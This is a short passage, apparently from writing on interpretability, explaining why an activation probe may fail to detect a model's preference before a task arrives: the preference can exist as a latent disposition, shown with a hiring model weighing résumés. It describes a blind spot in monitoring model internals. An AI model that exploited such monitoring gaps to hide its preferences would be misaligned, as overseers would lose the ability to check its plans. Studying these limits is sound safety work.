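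The probe could find nothing even if the plan is true. Before the task arrives, the model has nothing to decide, and its preference may exist only as a disposition of the network that doesn't show in the activations. For example, a hiring model's tendency to put experience first might appear in the activations only when it reads the two résumés, after it has written the plan.
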